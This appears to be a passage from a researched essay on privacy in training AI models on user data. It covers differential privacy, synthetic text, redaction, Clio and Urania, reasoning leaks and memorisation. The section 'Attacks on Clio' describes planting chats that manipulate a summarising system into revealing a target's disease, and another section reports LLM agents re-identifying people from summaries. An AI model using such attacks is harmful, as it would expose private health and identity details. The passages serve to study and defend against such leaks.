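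Research on AI agents gives some reason to doubt that a skill can always be separated from the facts it was learned from. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a security and privacy study of an AI system, cites work in which researchers recovered private information from an agent's memory just by sending it queries, and other work on how agents' learned skills can retain sensitive information from earlier interactions. These agents carry information from one task to the next, so the results may not apply to fine-tuning.

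In *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) argues that the harm lies in the model's ability to infer. He says companies use ordinary interactions to build that ability, then apply it for purposes far removed from the original setting. He wants regulators to audit what a model can infer as well as what its developer stores. On his account, deleting every name from the training set would not solve the problem, since the model could still get better at detecting pregnancies.

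It is unclear how much training on real mailboxes improves a model's ability to infer things about people's lives, because models could already match careful human readers in 2023. But a small improvement would not help developers' case much. Google's main reason for using real people's data is that personal agents need it to become effective, and that reason is weak if the data adds little. If the improvement is large, training adds a good deal to the ability that worries Ogbogu.

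## The case for requiring a mathematical guarantee

Many computer scientists who work on privacy would not accept a filter or a loss mask as protection. In their view, rewriting a text protects nobody unless someone can quantify how much of the original may still get through. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, calls it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature, because the model that writes the invented records may copy real ones. Summaries are harder to defend as private, since they are meant to preserve what the original said. The guide recommends filtering out personal details, but only as an extra layer of protection. A filter's designer has to foresee what an attacker will look for and what other information the attacker already has.

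### What the guarantee promises

These researchers want a guarantee called differential privacy. Suppose a developer trains a model twice, once with Dana's record and once without it. Training involves chance, so each run could produce many different models. If each possible model is about as likely with Dana's record as without it, nobody can learn much about her record by studying the model.

Formally, a randomised algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

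$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Here $M$ could be the training process, and $S$ could be all the models that complete "Dana Whitlock has" with "cancer". A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection.

If an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer trained on Dana's record, the observer's odds are 1 to 1. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, Bayes' rule implies that studying the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{1}\approx 2.72$, so the observer can become at most $2.72/3.72$, or about 73%, confident. An observer who started at 1% could reach at most 2.7%. These limits hold for any method of attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

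The term $\delta$ allows for a chance of failure, which has to be very small. An algorithm that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes their whole file satisfies the inequality with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$, if the two datasets differ by swapping one person for another. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore suggest a $\delta$ below $1/n$, such as $1/n^{1.1}$.

An ordinary summary fails this test. The summariser will almost certainly write that Dana has an oncology appointment on Thursday if her email is in the mailbox, and almost certainly won't if it isn't. The ratio of the two probabilities is enormous, and asking the model to paraphrase more freely doesn't put any known limit on it.

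Once an output meets the definition, no later computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless that computation also uses the private data. A developer could publish a differentially private dataset, train ten models on it and let contractors read all of it without further loss of privacy. This would solve the problem of human reviewers, which masking doesn't address. Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* describes using such data to build classifiers for unsafe content and notes that engineers can inspect the records by hand.

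The guarantee limits only how much any one record can affect the model. A differentially private model can still learn that vitamins and a cancelled wine subscription suggest pregnancy, because it would have learned this without any particular customer's data. It can then apply the pattern to any mailbox it reads. So differential privacy limits what a model stores about the people in its training data, but it does not address Ogbogu's worry about models that get better at making inferences.

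### Training with noise

The usual way to train a language model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, the developer computes a gradient for each example, which is a list of numbers showing how to change the weights to lower the loss on that example. DP-SGD adds restrictions to each step:

1. **Sample.** Pick a random batch of about $B$ examples.
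2. **Clip.** Compute each example's gradient $g_i$ separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. **Add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise in proportion to $C$.
4. **Update.** Divide by $B$ and adjust the weights.
5. **Count.** Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right),$$

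where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. If a conversation about a rare disease has a gradient of length 8 and $C$ is 1, clipping divides it by 8. The noise then hides whether that conversation was there at all. A lesson that thousands of examples share survives, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same size.

If each of a thousand training steps has a privacy loss of at most $\varepsilon=0.01$, simple addition gives a total of at most 10. A better theorem lowers this bound to about 1.8 if $\delta$ is allowed to increase by one in a million. Sampling lowers it further, because any one example is absent from most batches.

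This count is also easy to get wrong. The standard calculation assumes the software picks each example for each batch independently, but most software shuffles the data and works through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues cite research in which this mismatch made the true $\varepsilon$ up to four times the stated one.

### One email, many summaries

The definition protects "one record", and the developer decides what a record is. For derived data, this choice matters more than almost anything else.

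Suppose a developer treats each summary as a record and guarantees $\varepsilon=1$ for each. Dana asks about her treatment all year, and twenty summaries of her emails go into training. The guarantee for all twenty together weakens to as much as $\varepsilon=20$. At that level, an observer's confidence could rise from 50% to within two billionths of certainty, which makes the guarantee worthless for her. To keep Dana's total at $\varepsilon=1$ under this rule, the developer would need $\varepsilon=0.05$ per summary, which requires far more noise.

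Twenty is the worst case, and the real loss may be smaller. Still, derived data makes the problem worse than raw data does. A developer who trained on the raw email once would have one record to protect, while summaries produce many records from the same email. Because each summary is worded differently, deduplication software may not detect that they all concern the same appointment.

| One record is | What the guarantee hides | What can escape it |
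|---|---|---|
| One training example | Whether a particular summary was used | Dana's illness, if many summaries mention it |
| One user | Everything from Dana's account | Ruth's pregnancy, if several relatives' accounts mention it |
| One fact | Every mention of the pregnancy, by anyone | Nothing, if someone could find every mention |

Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting each user's data as a whole, or that of larger groups, whenever possible. The simplest way to do this is to cap the number of examples from each user and calculate the privacy guarantee for that number. A developer that removes account identifiers before training, as Google does before human review, would have to apply the cap first, while it can still tell which examples came from which user.

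Emails make this harder because they belong to more than one person. *It's My Data Too* (2025) counts an email against the quota of everyone attached to it. Finding the largest set of emails that keeps everyone within their quota is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical approximation for very large datasets. In each round, the software proposes emails on behalf of each user and keeps an email only if all its owners "agree", which it determines from their quotas without asking them.

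Even so, the method can only count people whom the records name as owners. If Dana emails their brother about Ruth's pregnancy, the email counts as Dana's and the brother's data. If Dana asks Gemini about it, the chat probably counts as Dana's alone. Ruth may not have an account. Ponomareva and colleagues reply that a fact known to five users still has some protection, with an $\varepsilon$ five times as large. This is true, but if $\varepsilon=1$ per user, an observer's confidence in the fact could rise from 50% to 99.3%.

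In its June terms for Gemini, Google promises to use "techniques like differential privacy". Such a promise means little until the company also states the privacy parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and what it counts as one record.

### Private synthetic text

A developer can use the private data to produce differentially private synthetic text and then train the assistant on that text in the ordinary way, instead of adding noise when training the assistant. Ponomareva and colleagues compare three methods.

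The method that produces the best synthetic text is to fine-tune a language model on the private records with DP-SGD, then have it write new ones. This works best with more than 10,000 records, and the model can generate any amount of text without further privacy loss. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the model memorised in pre-training.

A quicker method, called DP inference, needs no training. The developer puts different private records into many parallel prompts, each asking for a similar text. The system combines the predictions for the next token, adds randomness, picks a token, and repeats. Every token uses up some of the privacy budget, so at $\varepsilon=10$, roughly 1,000 private records yield only about 25 synthetic texts of 200 tokens each.

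In private evolution, a model writes candidate texts without seeing any private data. Each private record then counts as a vote for the candidate whose embedding is closest to its own. The developer adds noise to the totals, keeps the candidates with the most votes, has the model write variations on them, and repeats the vote. This can work with fewer than 1,000 records and with $\varepsilon$ below 1, but someone has to write good prompts for data they aren't allowed to read.

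Newer research aims to get better results or use less computation with the same privacy budget. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a system that first estimates, with added noise, which topics are common, then fine-tunes a 140-million-parameter generator to write about them. Its text was as good as or slightly better than that of a model more than ten times larger. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) instead groups the embeddings of private texts with a differentially private algorithm and uses the result to guide a diffusion language model.

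### Apple's voting phones

Apple uses a method much like private evolution to improve features such as email summaries. As Apple explains in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, it first has a language model write many messages on a variety of topics, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" Apple sends the embeddings of these messages to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails, which never leave the device, and sends back a noisy signal of which message was the closest match. If many devices pick the tennis message, Apple can add a similar message about football to the next round.

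Noisy votes are useful because a phone's owner can always plausibly deny the vote. In a simplified version, there are ten candidate messages, and each phone secretly flips a coin. On heads it reports its true choice, and on tails it reports one of the ten at random. A phone therefore reports its true choice 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 11, so $\varepsilon=\ln 11\approx 2.4$.

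Suppose that tennis is the true choice of 20,000 phones out of 100,000. Apple would expect about 15,000 votes for tennis: 10,000 sincere votes and 5,000 of the 50,000 random ones. Subtracting 5,000 and doubling the rest gives 20,000. Apple would know how popular tennis is without knowing who plays it.

Apple doesn't give the value of $\varepsilon$ it uses in this account. For short prompts in its emoji generator, Apple says only that hundreds of people must use a term before the company can discover that term.

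The design protects privacy in a way that $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure. Because a model writes the candidates without seeing anyone's mail, an email about Ruth can at most move a vote towards messages about pregnancy. Her name can't pass from the emails into the training text, even if ten relatives discuss her. This solves much of the problem of facts that spread across inboxes.

The drawback is that phones can vote only for what a model has already written. Their votes may be enough to learn which topics people write about, but would be much less useful for finding mistakes that nobody at the company has imagined, which is a developer's best reason for looking at real requests.

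### Google's keyboard and VaultGemma

Google already trains some models for Gboard, its phone keyboard, with a formal privacy guarantee. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that every Gboard language model that learns from user data now uses federated learning with differential privacy. The protection is per device. Xu and Zhang don't give the value of $\varepsilon$.

Gboard also provides evidence on the value and limits of invented data. Google asked large models, trained on public text, to turn articles into phone conversations and to make up family chats. Small keyboard models pre-trained on the results were 22.8% better, in relative terms, at predicting the next word than models pre-trained on ordinary web text. This didn't require anyone to read users' messages. But Xu and Zhang report that further training on real user data, with differential privacy, improves the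 models significantly and is "still critical" before launch.

Phones can't easily train larger models, so Google trains a small model on users' phones with differential privacy and uses its scores to judge which synthetic examples look most like real typing. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes how these scores, along with results from live tests, determine how much weight each example gets when Google trains its proofreading model. A similar method could in principle pick out realistic synthetic mailboxes for Gemini.

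Google trained all of VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, under the guarantee from the start, using DP-SGD with $\varepsilon\le 2$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares the model with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and with a similar model trained without noise.

| Test (score in per cent) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
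|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google's team concludes that private training now gives results comparable to those of ordinary training about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design. In return, the team detected no memorisation. They gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never produced the next 50, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without the guarantee reproduced training text at a detectable rate.

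The guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, not to people, and some documents appeared in the training mixture up to seven times. By the same arithmetic as for Dana's summaries, a document that filled one sequence and appeared seven times would have a weaker guarantee, $\varepsilon=14$.

### What the noise costs

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that besides lowering scores, private training makes models state more falsehoods. They fine-tuned a model with six billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on AI products that were newer than anything it had seen. They then asked it to write the articles itself and checked its claims against the originals. For the AI articles, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private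 fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at $\varepsilon=8$ brought no measurable improvement in its accuracy about these products.

In a cleaner test, Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. When $\varepsilon$ was 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those it saw 900 times.

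This is a serious failure for a model that should know about new products or drugs, but it looks useful to a developer who wants to train on users' private lives, because a model that can't learn a fact after 900 repetitions is unlikely to learn Woodward's licence plate from one chat. The same study found that private fine-tuning did no significant damage to what the model already knew from pre-training. An assistant could therefore get its general knowledge from public text, learn skills from users through training with added noise, and look up personal facts when it needs them.

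None of these studies tested how well a model trained with DP-SGD would learn those skills. It might fail to learn rare but useful lessons, such as what to do when a refund follows a purchase, because DP-SGD can't distinguish them from the private facts it is meant to suppress.

### When ε is large

Another objection is that developers often choose an $\varepsilon$ too large to guarantee much privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues call values up to 1 strong and values up to 10 reasonable, and say that the lowest values are not yet practical for training large models on text. But $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so a guarantee with $\varepsilon=10$ would let an observer go from 50% to 99.995% confidence that a person's data was used. Later in the same guide, they describe $\varepsilon=10$ as "formally almost vacuous".

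Whether the guarantee is vacuous depends on the secret. Suppose Woodward's licence plate has seven characters, each a letter or a digit, which gives about 78 billion possibilities. If an attacker can do no better than a random guess beforehand, a model with $\varepsilon=10$ can raise the chance of a correct guess to at most one in 3.5 million, plus $\delta$, which is excellent protection. But "Dana has cancer" is either true or false, so an attacker starts with a fair chance of being right, and the same $\varepsilon$ gives almost no protection. Many of the inferences a developer would train on are similarly easy to guess.

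Ponomareva and colleagues reply that the mathematics assumes an attacker who knows every training record except the one being targeted and can examine every intermediate version of the model. Real attackers know much less, so the real leakage is probably smaller. They recommend checking this with an audit. The developer plants artificial records, called canaries, in the training data, then tests whether an attack on the finished model can distinguish them from similar records that were left out.

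An audit is worth doing, partly because a small programming error can void the guarantee without anyone noticing. But an audit can only show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, and a better attack might find more. A company that trusts $\varepsilon=10$ mainly because of an audit is relying on the same kind of evidence as a company that filters its data and then attacks its own model. A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks someone has tried, but this is a strong argument for requiring one only when $\varepsilon$ is small.

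### Records and secrets

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) raise an objection that a smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't fully answer. They argue that differential privacy protects records, but people care about secrets, and in ordinary language a secret rarely stays in one record. In their example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce. Bob replies with a question about custody of the children, and then tells Charlie. Removing everything Alice wrote leaves the divorce in both of Bob's messages. They also found a real Enron email in which an employee sent their wife's social security number to a colleague.

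They also reject the idea that a widely shared fact must be less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, for a year before publishing anything. With $\varepsilon=1$ per user, the guarantee for something 300 people discuss weakens to $\varepsilon=300$.

Brown and colleagues argue that people need protection for each secret, so that a model turns out about the same whether or not its training data mentions Alice's divorce anywhere. To provide this, a developer would have to recognise every message that alludes to the divorce, including one about custody. Differential privacy is attractive largely because it works without anyone interpreting the text.

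Ponomareva and colleagues agree that protection per secret would be ideal but is currently unrealistic, and that facts shared between users get weaker protection. They propose filtering out personal details first, protecting whole users, and planting each canary several times to see how well the model protects a secret that a small group shares. This combination would help more with the social security number, which a filter can recognise, than with the question about custody.

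The objection does not justify relying on filters alone. Brown and colleagues think filters catch only a tiny share of the private information in text, and they say training with differential privacy is better for users than training the same model without it. They propose a rule stricter than either approach: developers should train shared models only on text that people meant for the public, and adapt a model to someone's private data only if that person alone will use it. Under that rule, Gemini could still read Dana's email to tell her when to leave home, but Google could not use the email or any summary of it to train a model for other people.

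## How much of the source survives summarising and redaction

The developers' case assumes that turning raw data into derived data removes the information that could identify or hurt someone. Researchers can test this by giving an attacker the altered text and measuring what the attacker recovers.

Suppose Dana, who teaches physics, sends a colleague this email:

> Hi Priya, I start chemotherapy on 14 March, so could Tom take my Thursday physics class? I've also had to drop out of playing the organ at the lifeboat service in Porthwen. Dana Whitlock, 07700 900142

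A developer could treat it in four ways before training on it.

| Treatment | What remains | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names and numbers | "Hi [name], I start chemotherapy on [date], so could [name] take my Thursday physics class? I've also had to drop out of playing the organ at the lifeboat service in [place]." | Dana's illness, and enough to find her |
| Paraphrase | A physics teacher needs someone to cover a weekly lesson during her cancer treatment, and can't play the organ at a service for the lifeboat crew. | The same |
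| Task summary | The user wants a colleague to cover her work during medical treatment. | That some user is ill |
| Category count | 4,100 requests this month concerned cover at work. | Almost nothing about Dana |

The redacted version has no name in it, but anyone in Porthwen would recognise her. Each fact is ordinary, and very few people share all of them. Suppose that a country has 60 million people, and that one in 3,000 teaches physics, one in 5,000 plays the organ in church and one in 100 lives near a lifeboat station. If these facts are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three is

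$$60{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{3{,}000}\times\frac{1}{5{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}=0.04.$$

So if Dana fits the description, there is about a 96% chance that nobody else does. People are similarly easy to single out in real data. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87% of Americans, and that four locations with their times are enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records.

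### Redaction and paraphrase

In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the source survives several such treatments. They used patient descriptions from US medical licensing questions and real ChatGPT conversations. Their simulated attacker knew three facts about each person, reworded so they wouldn't match the text exactly. A search program picked the treated record that best fitted these facts, and a language model then compared that record with the original, fact by fact.

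The table gives the results for the patient descriptions. It also gives the share of exam questions that a small model answered correctly from the treated text, as a measure of the text's usefulness.

| Treatment | Facts still recoverable | Exam questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's redaction tool | 74% | 67% |
| Redaction by a model, then paraphrase | 67% | 67% |
| Repeated editing against a model's guesses | 47% | 62% |
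| Synthetic descriptions | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic, with differential privacy ($\varepsilon=3$) | 8% | 41% |
| No patient description at all | – | 44% |

Microsoft's tool, which removes names, addresses and dates but leaves the medical and social history, hardly helped. The search still found the right patient 79% of the time, compared with 92% for untouched text. The test could exaggerate the problem, because these patients are fictional and exam writers presumably leave out most of the clutter of real notes. But 74% of the facts also survived the tool in the real ChatGPT conversations.

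Of the four treatments that edit each record, paraphrase left the least wording in common with the source, but two-thirds of the facts remained. A developer who checks summaries only for copied phrases could therefore wrongly conclude that they are safe.

Only differential privacy hid nearly everything, but it badly damaged the text. The small model did better with no patient description than with a synthetic one generated under differential privacy. One synthetic description said the patient was in good general health and had a mass in his abdomen. Xin and colleagues generated the text with GPT-2, a model from 2019, so newer generators should do better. It is also unclear how much of the protection came from the privacy guarantee. At $\varepsilon=1{,}024$, where the guarantee has no practical value, the share of recoverable facts still fell to 10%, perhaps because the noise had left the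 model unable to describe a specific patient.

The repeated editing comes from *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024). The same researchers had earlier found that GPT-4 could infer personal details from Reddit comments. In each round of editing, an adversary model infers the writer's age, location and other attributes and identifies the clues it used. Another model edits those clues, and the adversary model runs again.

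This catches clues that ordinary redaction can't. One comment contains no place name for a redaction tool to remove, but its writer recalls walking over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. That points to Glendale, Arizona, where a dancer in a shark costume became famous during the 2015 Super Bowl half-time show.

GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original text of 426 Reddit profiles, 66.3% after Microsoft's redaction and 41.6% after five rounds of editing. Paraphrase alone did little for privacy and badly damaged the text. The editing worked best on precise details. After three rounds, GPT-4 identified the right city 1.3% of the time, but the right country 46.1% of the time. Participants in a 50-person study also found the edited comments much easier to read than the redacted ones, which were full of masked words.

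This method is the best of the redaction methods, but it needs a list of what to hide. Staab and colleagues listed eight attributes, and a mention of playing the organ survived because it didn't fall under any of them. Xin and colleagues give the same reason for the survival of 47% of patient facts.

### Identifying people from summaries

Lermen and colleagues tested something closer to what Google trains on. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts. The researchers removed names, usernames and personal links from the profile, then gave it to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for the rest. The process cost between one and four dollars per person.

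The 67% success rate is probably too high for people who want to stay hidden, because they probably reveal less than people who link a forum account to their real name. A more realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted and published. Of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, the agent appeared to identify nine, although nobody could confirm the matches. Lermen and colleagues also cite a study in which even the best models struggled to name the people in anonymised court decisions.

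The risk of re-identification grows with the number of details. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments in a general Reddit film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. At a threshold where nine in ten matches were right, they found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A summary of one email may be fairly safe even if a year's worth of summaries is not, provided nobody can tell which ones are about the same person. This is a good reason to disconnect chats from accounts before reviewers see them, as Google does. Disconnecting them helps less if a single conversation contains ten details about the user, or if a summary of the user's memories appears above it, as in OpenAI's review project.

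### Clio

The task summary of Dana's email leaves out her job, her hobby and her village. Anthropic has built the most developed system for producing summaries like this safely, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*. Anthropic made Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. It doesn't produce training examples, but a developer who wanted safer ones could copy most of its steps:

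1. A small model reads each chat and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wants done. It has instructions to leave out private information. Each answer is called a facet.
2. The system converts the facets into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. It drops any cluster that comes from too few chats or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of facets from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private information.
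5. Another model scores each description for privacy, and the system discards those that fail.

Dana's request might end up in a cluster called "Write messages about absence from work", with thousands of others.

Tamkin and colleagues ran the privacy scorer on 5,000 chats at different stages. About 10% of the raw chats contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the facets and none of the final cluster descriptions. The scorer was right 98% of the time on a separate set of 1,237 difficult examples. This is strong evidence that Clio removes most private information, but the result for clusters is less certain because 5,000 chats make far fewer clusters. If there were 100 clusters, for example, a true leak rate of 1% would still produce no leaks 37% of the time.

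The result also depends on what counts as private. Tamkin and colleagues counted information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation, which an illness alone doesn't do. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a test of Clio's extraction step on 100 invented medical chats, using small models from four developers. Anthropic's model kept the disease in 49% of the facets and the person's age in 22%. The leakiest model kept the disease in 73%. These figures are compatible with Clio's 1.5%, because every chat was medical and a disease counted as a leak whether or not it identified anyone. They suggest that a developer who wants summaries to leave out illnesses has to ask for this explicitly.

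### Attacks on Clio

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a copy of Clio running on their own computers. Their attacker knows a few facts about a target and plants chats meant to join the target's chat in a cluster and manipulate the models that write the descriptions. When the attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, the attack revealed the right disease for 39% of targets if Clio ran on Claude models and 81% if it ran on Alibaba's Qwen models. Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. These runs left out Clio's final privacy check, but in a separate test such checks missed major leaks.

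Larger samples gave better protection. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five of a target's symptoms could confidently extract the disease for 26% of targets when the sample held 1,000 other chats, but for only 2% when it held 100,000.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 chats each. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the resulting clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

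Anthropic considers planted chats possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would have to plant them without knowing when a study will take its sample, and the chats would then have to pass random sampling, the minimum sizes and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Clio's privacy then rests mainly on the attack being impractical, which the audit didn't test. Anthropic's answer seems good enough for most users, since few people have an enemy willing to flood Claude with chats to learn one diagnosis, but it is weaker for a politician or a dissident.

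Clio also loses some accuracy. It sorted 94% of about 19,500 invented chats into the right broad topic. But Anthropic warns in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying chats. For instance, if a researcher asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find one even where nothing went wrong.

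### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterpart to Clio, built by Google researchers, that has a mathematical privacy guarantee. The system groups chats into clusters with a differentially private algorithm and adds noise to the cluster sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords without seeing any of the chats.

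Dana's organ therefore can't appear in a description unless "organ" is on the list and enough other people mention it. Someone who plants chats can't get around this by including instructions for the model that writes the description, because that model never reads the chats. Google has since used Urania on real requests to its Nano Banana image generator, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026).

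Urania loses more topics as its privacy guarantee gets stronger. Liu and colleagues checked how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio were also found by Urania. Urania found 72% of them at its loosest setting and only 8% at its strictest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting isn't very strict, because the privacy losses from each step add up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 5 for each chat, and someone with many chats has even less protection.

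The surviving descriptions were decent by comparison. A model asked to choose between them and the ordinary ones picked Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, although it gave both very low marks as summaries of individual chats. Most of the loss comes from the topics that disappear. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics these were, but noise hides small clusters most easily, so they probably included the unusual requests a developer could learn most from.

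### Details in the reasoning

Removing personal details from the summary and the answer isn't enough if a developer also keeps the model's reasoning, as Google does. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models invented user profiles with 26 details each, and asked whether the models should share a particular detail in a situation such as booking a restaurant. The researchers told the models to write placeholders instead of personal details while reasoning. Of eight models, the one that complied most often used a placeholder in only about 5% of its reasoning records. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the records contained at least one detail from the profile.

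Most of the personal details in the models' reasoning were simply repeated. For example, a model asked for the user's age would write that the user was 34, then consider whether to reveal it. Making three of the models reason for longer led to more discreet answers but put more personal details in the reasoning.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) later found the same gap between reasoning and answers. Depending on the model, between 3% and 49% of replies had protected details in the reasoning that weren't in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data made no significant difference. Most of them reasoned in English and sometimes translated German, French or Italian records, so a filter that looks for the original wording would miss the translated details. All the models were openly available, so Gemini may behave better.

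Green and colleagues replaced personal details in a model's finished reasoning with placeholders before it answered. The models disclosed slightly less personal information, but their usefulness score fell by eight percentage points on average. A developer preparing training data can avoid this loss by using software to redact the reasoning after the user has received the answer. The software would have to replace each detail with the same invented one in both the reasoning and the answer, or the example would teach the model to give answers that its reasoning doesn't support.

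### What a developer can still train on

Redacted and paraphrased text keeps nearly all the facts in the original, which makes it almost as useful but also unsafe. Editing against an adversary removes considerably more of them, loses about seven percentage points on the medical questions, and would be a clear improvement on ordinary filtering. It suits requests where the developer knows in advance which kinds of detail are sensitive.

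A task summary like Clio's protects Dana much better, but a model can learn much less from it. It records that someone wanted a colleague to cover her work, but leaves out the email the model would have to search for, the timetable it would have to check and the reply it would have to write. A category count contains even less, though a developer can use it to see which requests are common enough to justify creating an invented mailbox.

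Google's terms don't show which of these it uses. "Summary" could mean the single line about cover at work, the paraphrase with the organ and the lifeboat crew or, as Google admits for brief emails, the email itself. Google could settle much of the question by running a test like Xin and colleagues' on its own filtered summaries and publishing the results.

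## What models memorise from derived text

A detail that remains in a summary does less harm if the model never memorises it. A developer training on thousands of requests like Dana's wants the model to learn how to find an appointment, not that Dana has cancer. Experiments show that a model can learn the skill, the fact or both from the same kind of text. Which it learns depends mostly on whether it can copy the fact from elsewhere in the example, how often and in how many wordings the fact appears, and which training method the developer uses.

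### Verbatim, approximate and factual memorisation

In verbatim memorisation, a model outputs a long passage that exactly matches its training text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* gives the example of the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in December 2023. The lawsuit included a 127-page exhibit showing that when GPT-4 was given the opening sentences of articles, it reproduced substantial parts of the rest.

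Approximate memorisation allows small differences between a model's output and the original text. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) counts an example as memorised if the edits needed to turn the output into the original amount to no more than a tenth of the original's length. A control model that never saw the example must also fail to produce it. This check excludes code that a model could predict without having seen the example, such as a closing bracket.

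In factual memorisation, a model can use facts from a passage without repeating its words. For example, it can answer "cancer" when asked what illness Dana Whitlock has, even if no training example contained that exact question and answer. This kind of memorisation matters most for derived data, because a summary has already changed the wording of the email. A test that looks only for copied phrases could find nothing even though the model can still reveal the diagnosis.

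### Measuring exposure

The standard measure of how well a model has stored a secret comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. An auditor plants a canary in the training data, such as "Dana's number is" followed by seven random digits. After training, the auditor ranks all ten million possible numbers by how likely the model considers each one. The exposure of the true number is

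$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible secrets})-\log_2(\text{rank of the true secret}).$$

If the true number ranks first, its exposure is the maximum, $\log_2 10{,}000{,}000\approx 23.3$ bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 13.3 bits, and someone following the model's ranking would find it in 1,000 guesses instead of the five million or so that random guessing would take on average. A number the model never saw typically ranks about halfway down the list, which gives an exposure of about 1 bit.

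Even when a secret ranks as the most likely candidate, the model may not output it. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the canary ranked first among a billion nine-digit numbers, but the model gave the highest probability to a wrong first digit. A user who let the model finish the sentence would have seen a different number, while someone who already knew the first few digits could have recovered the rest.

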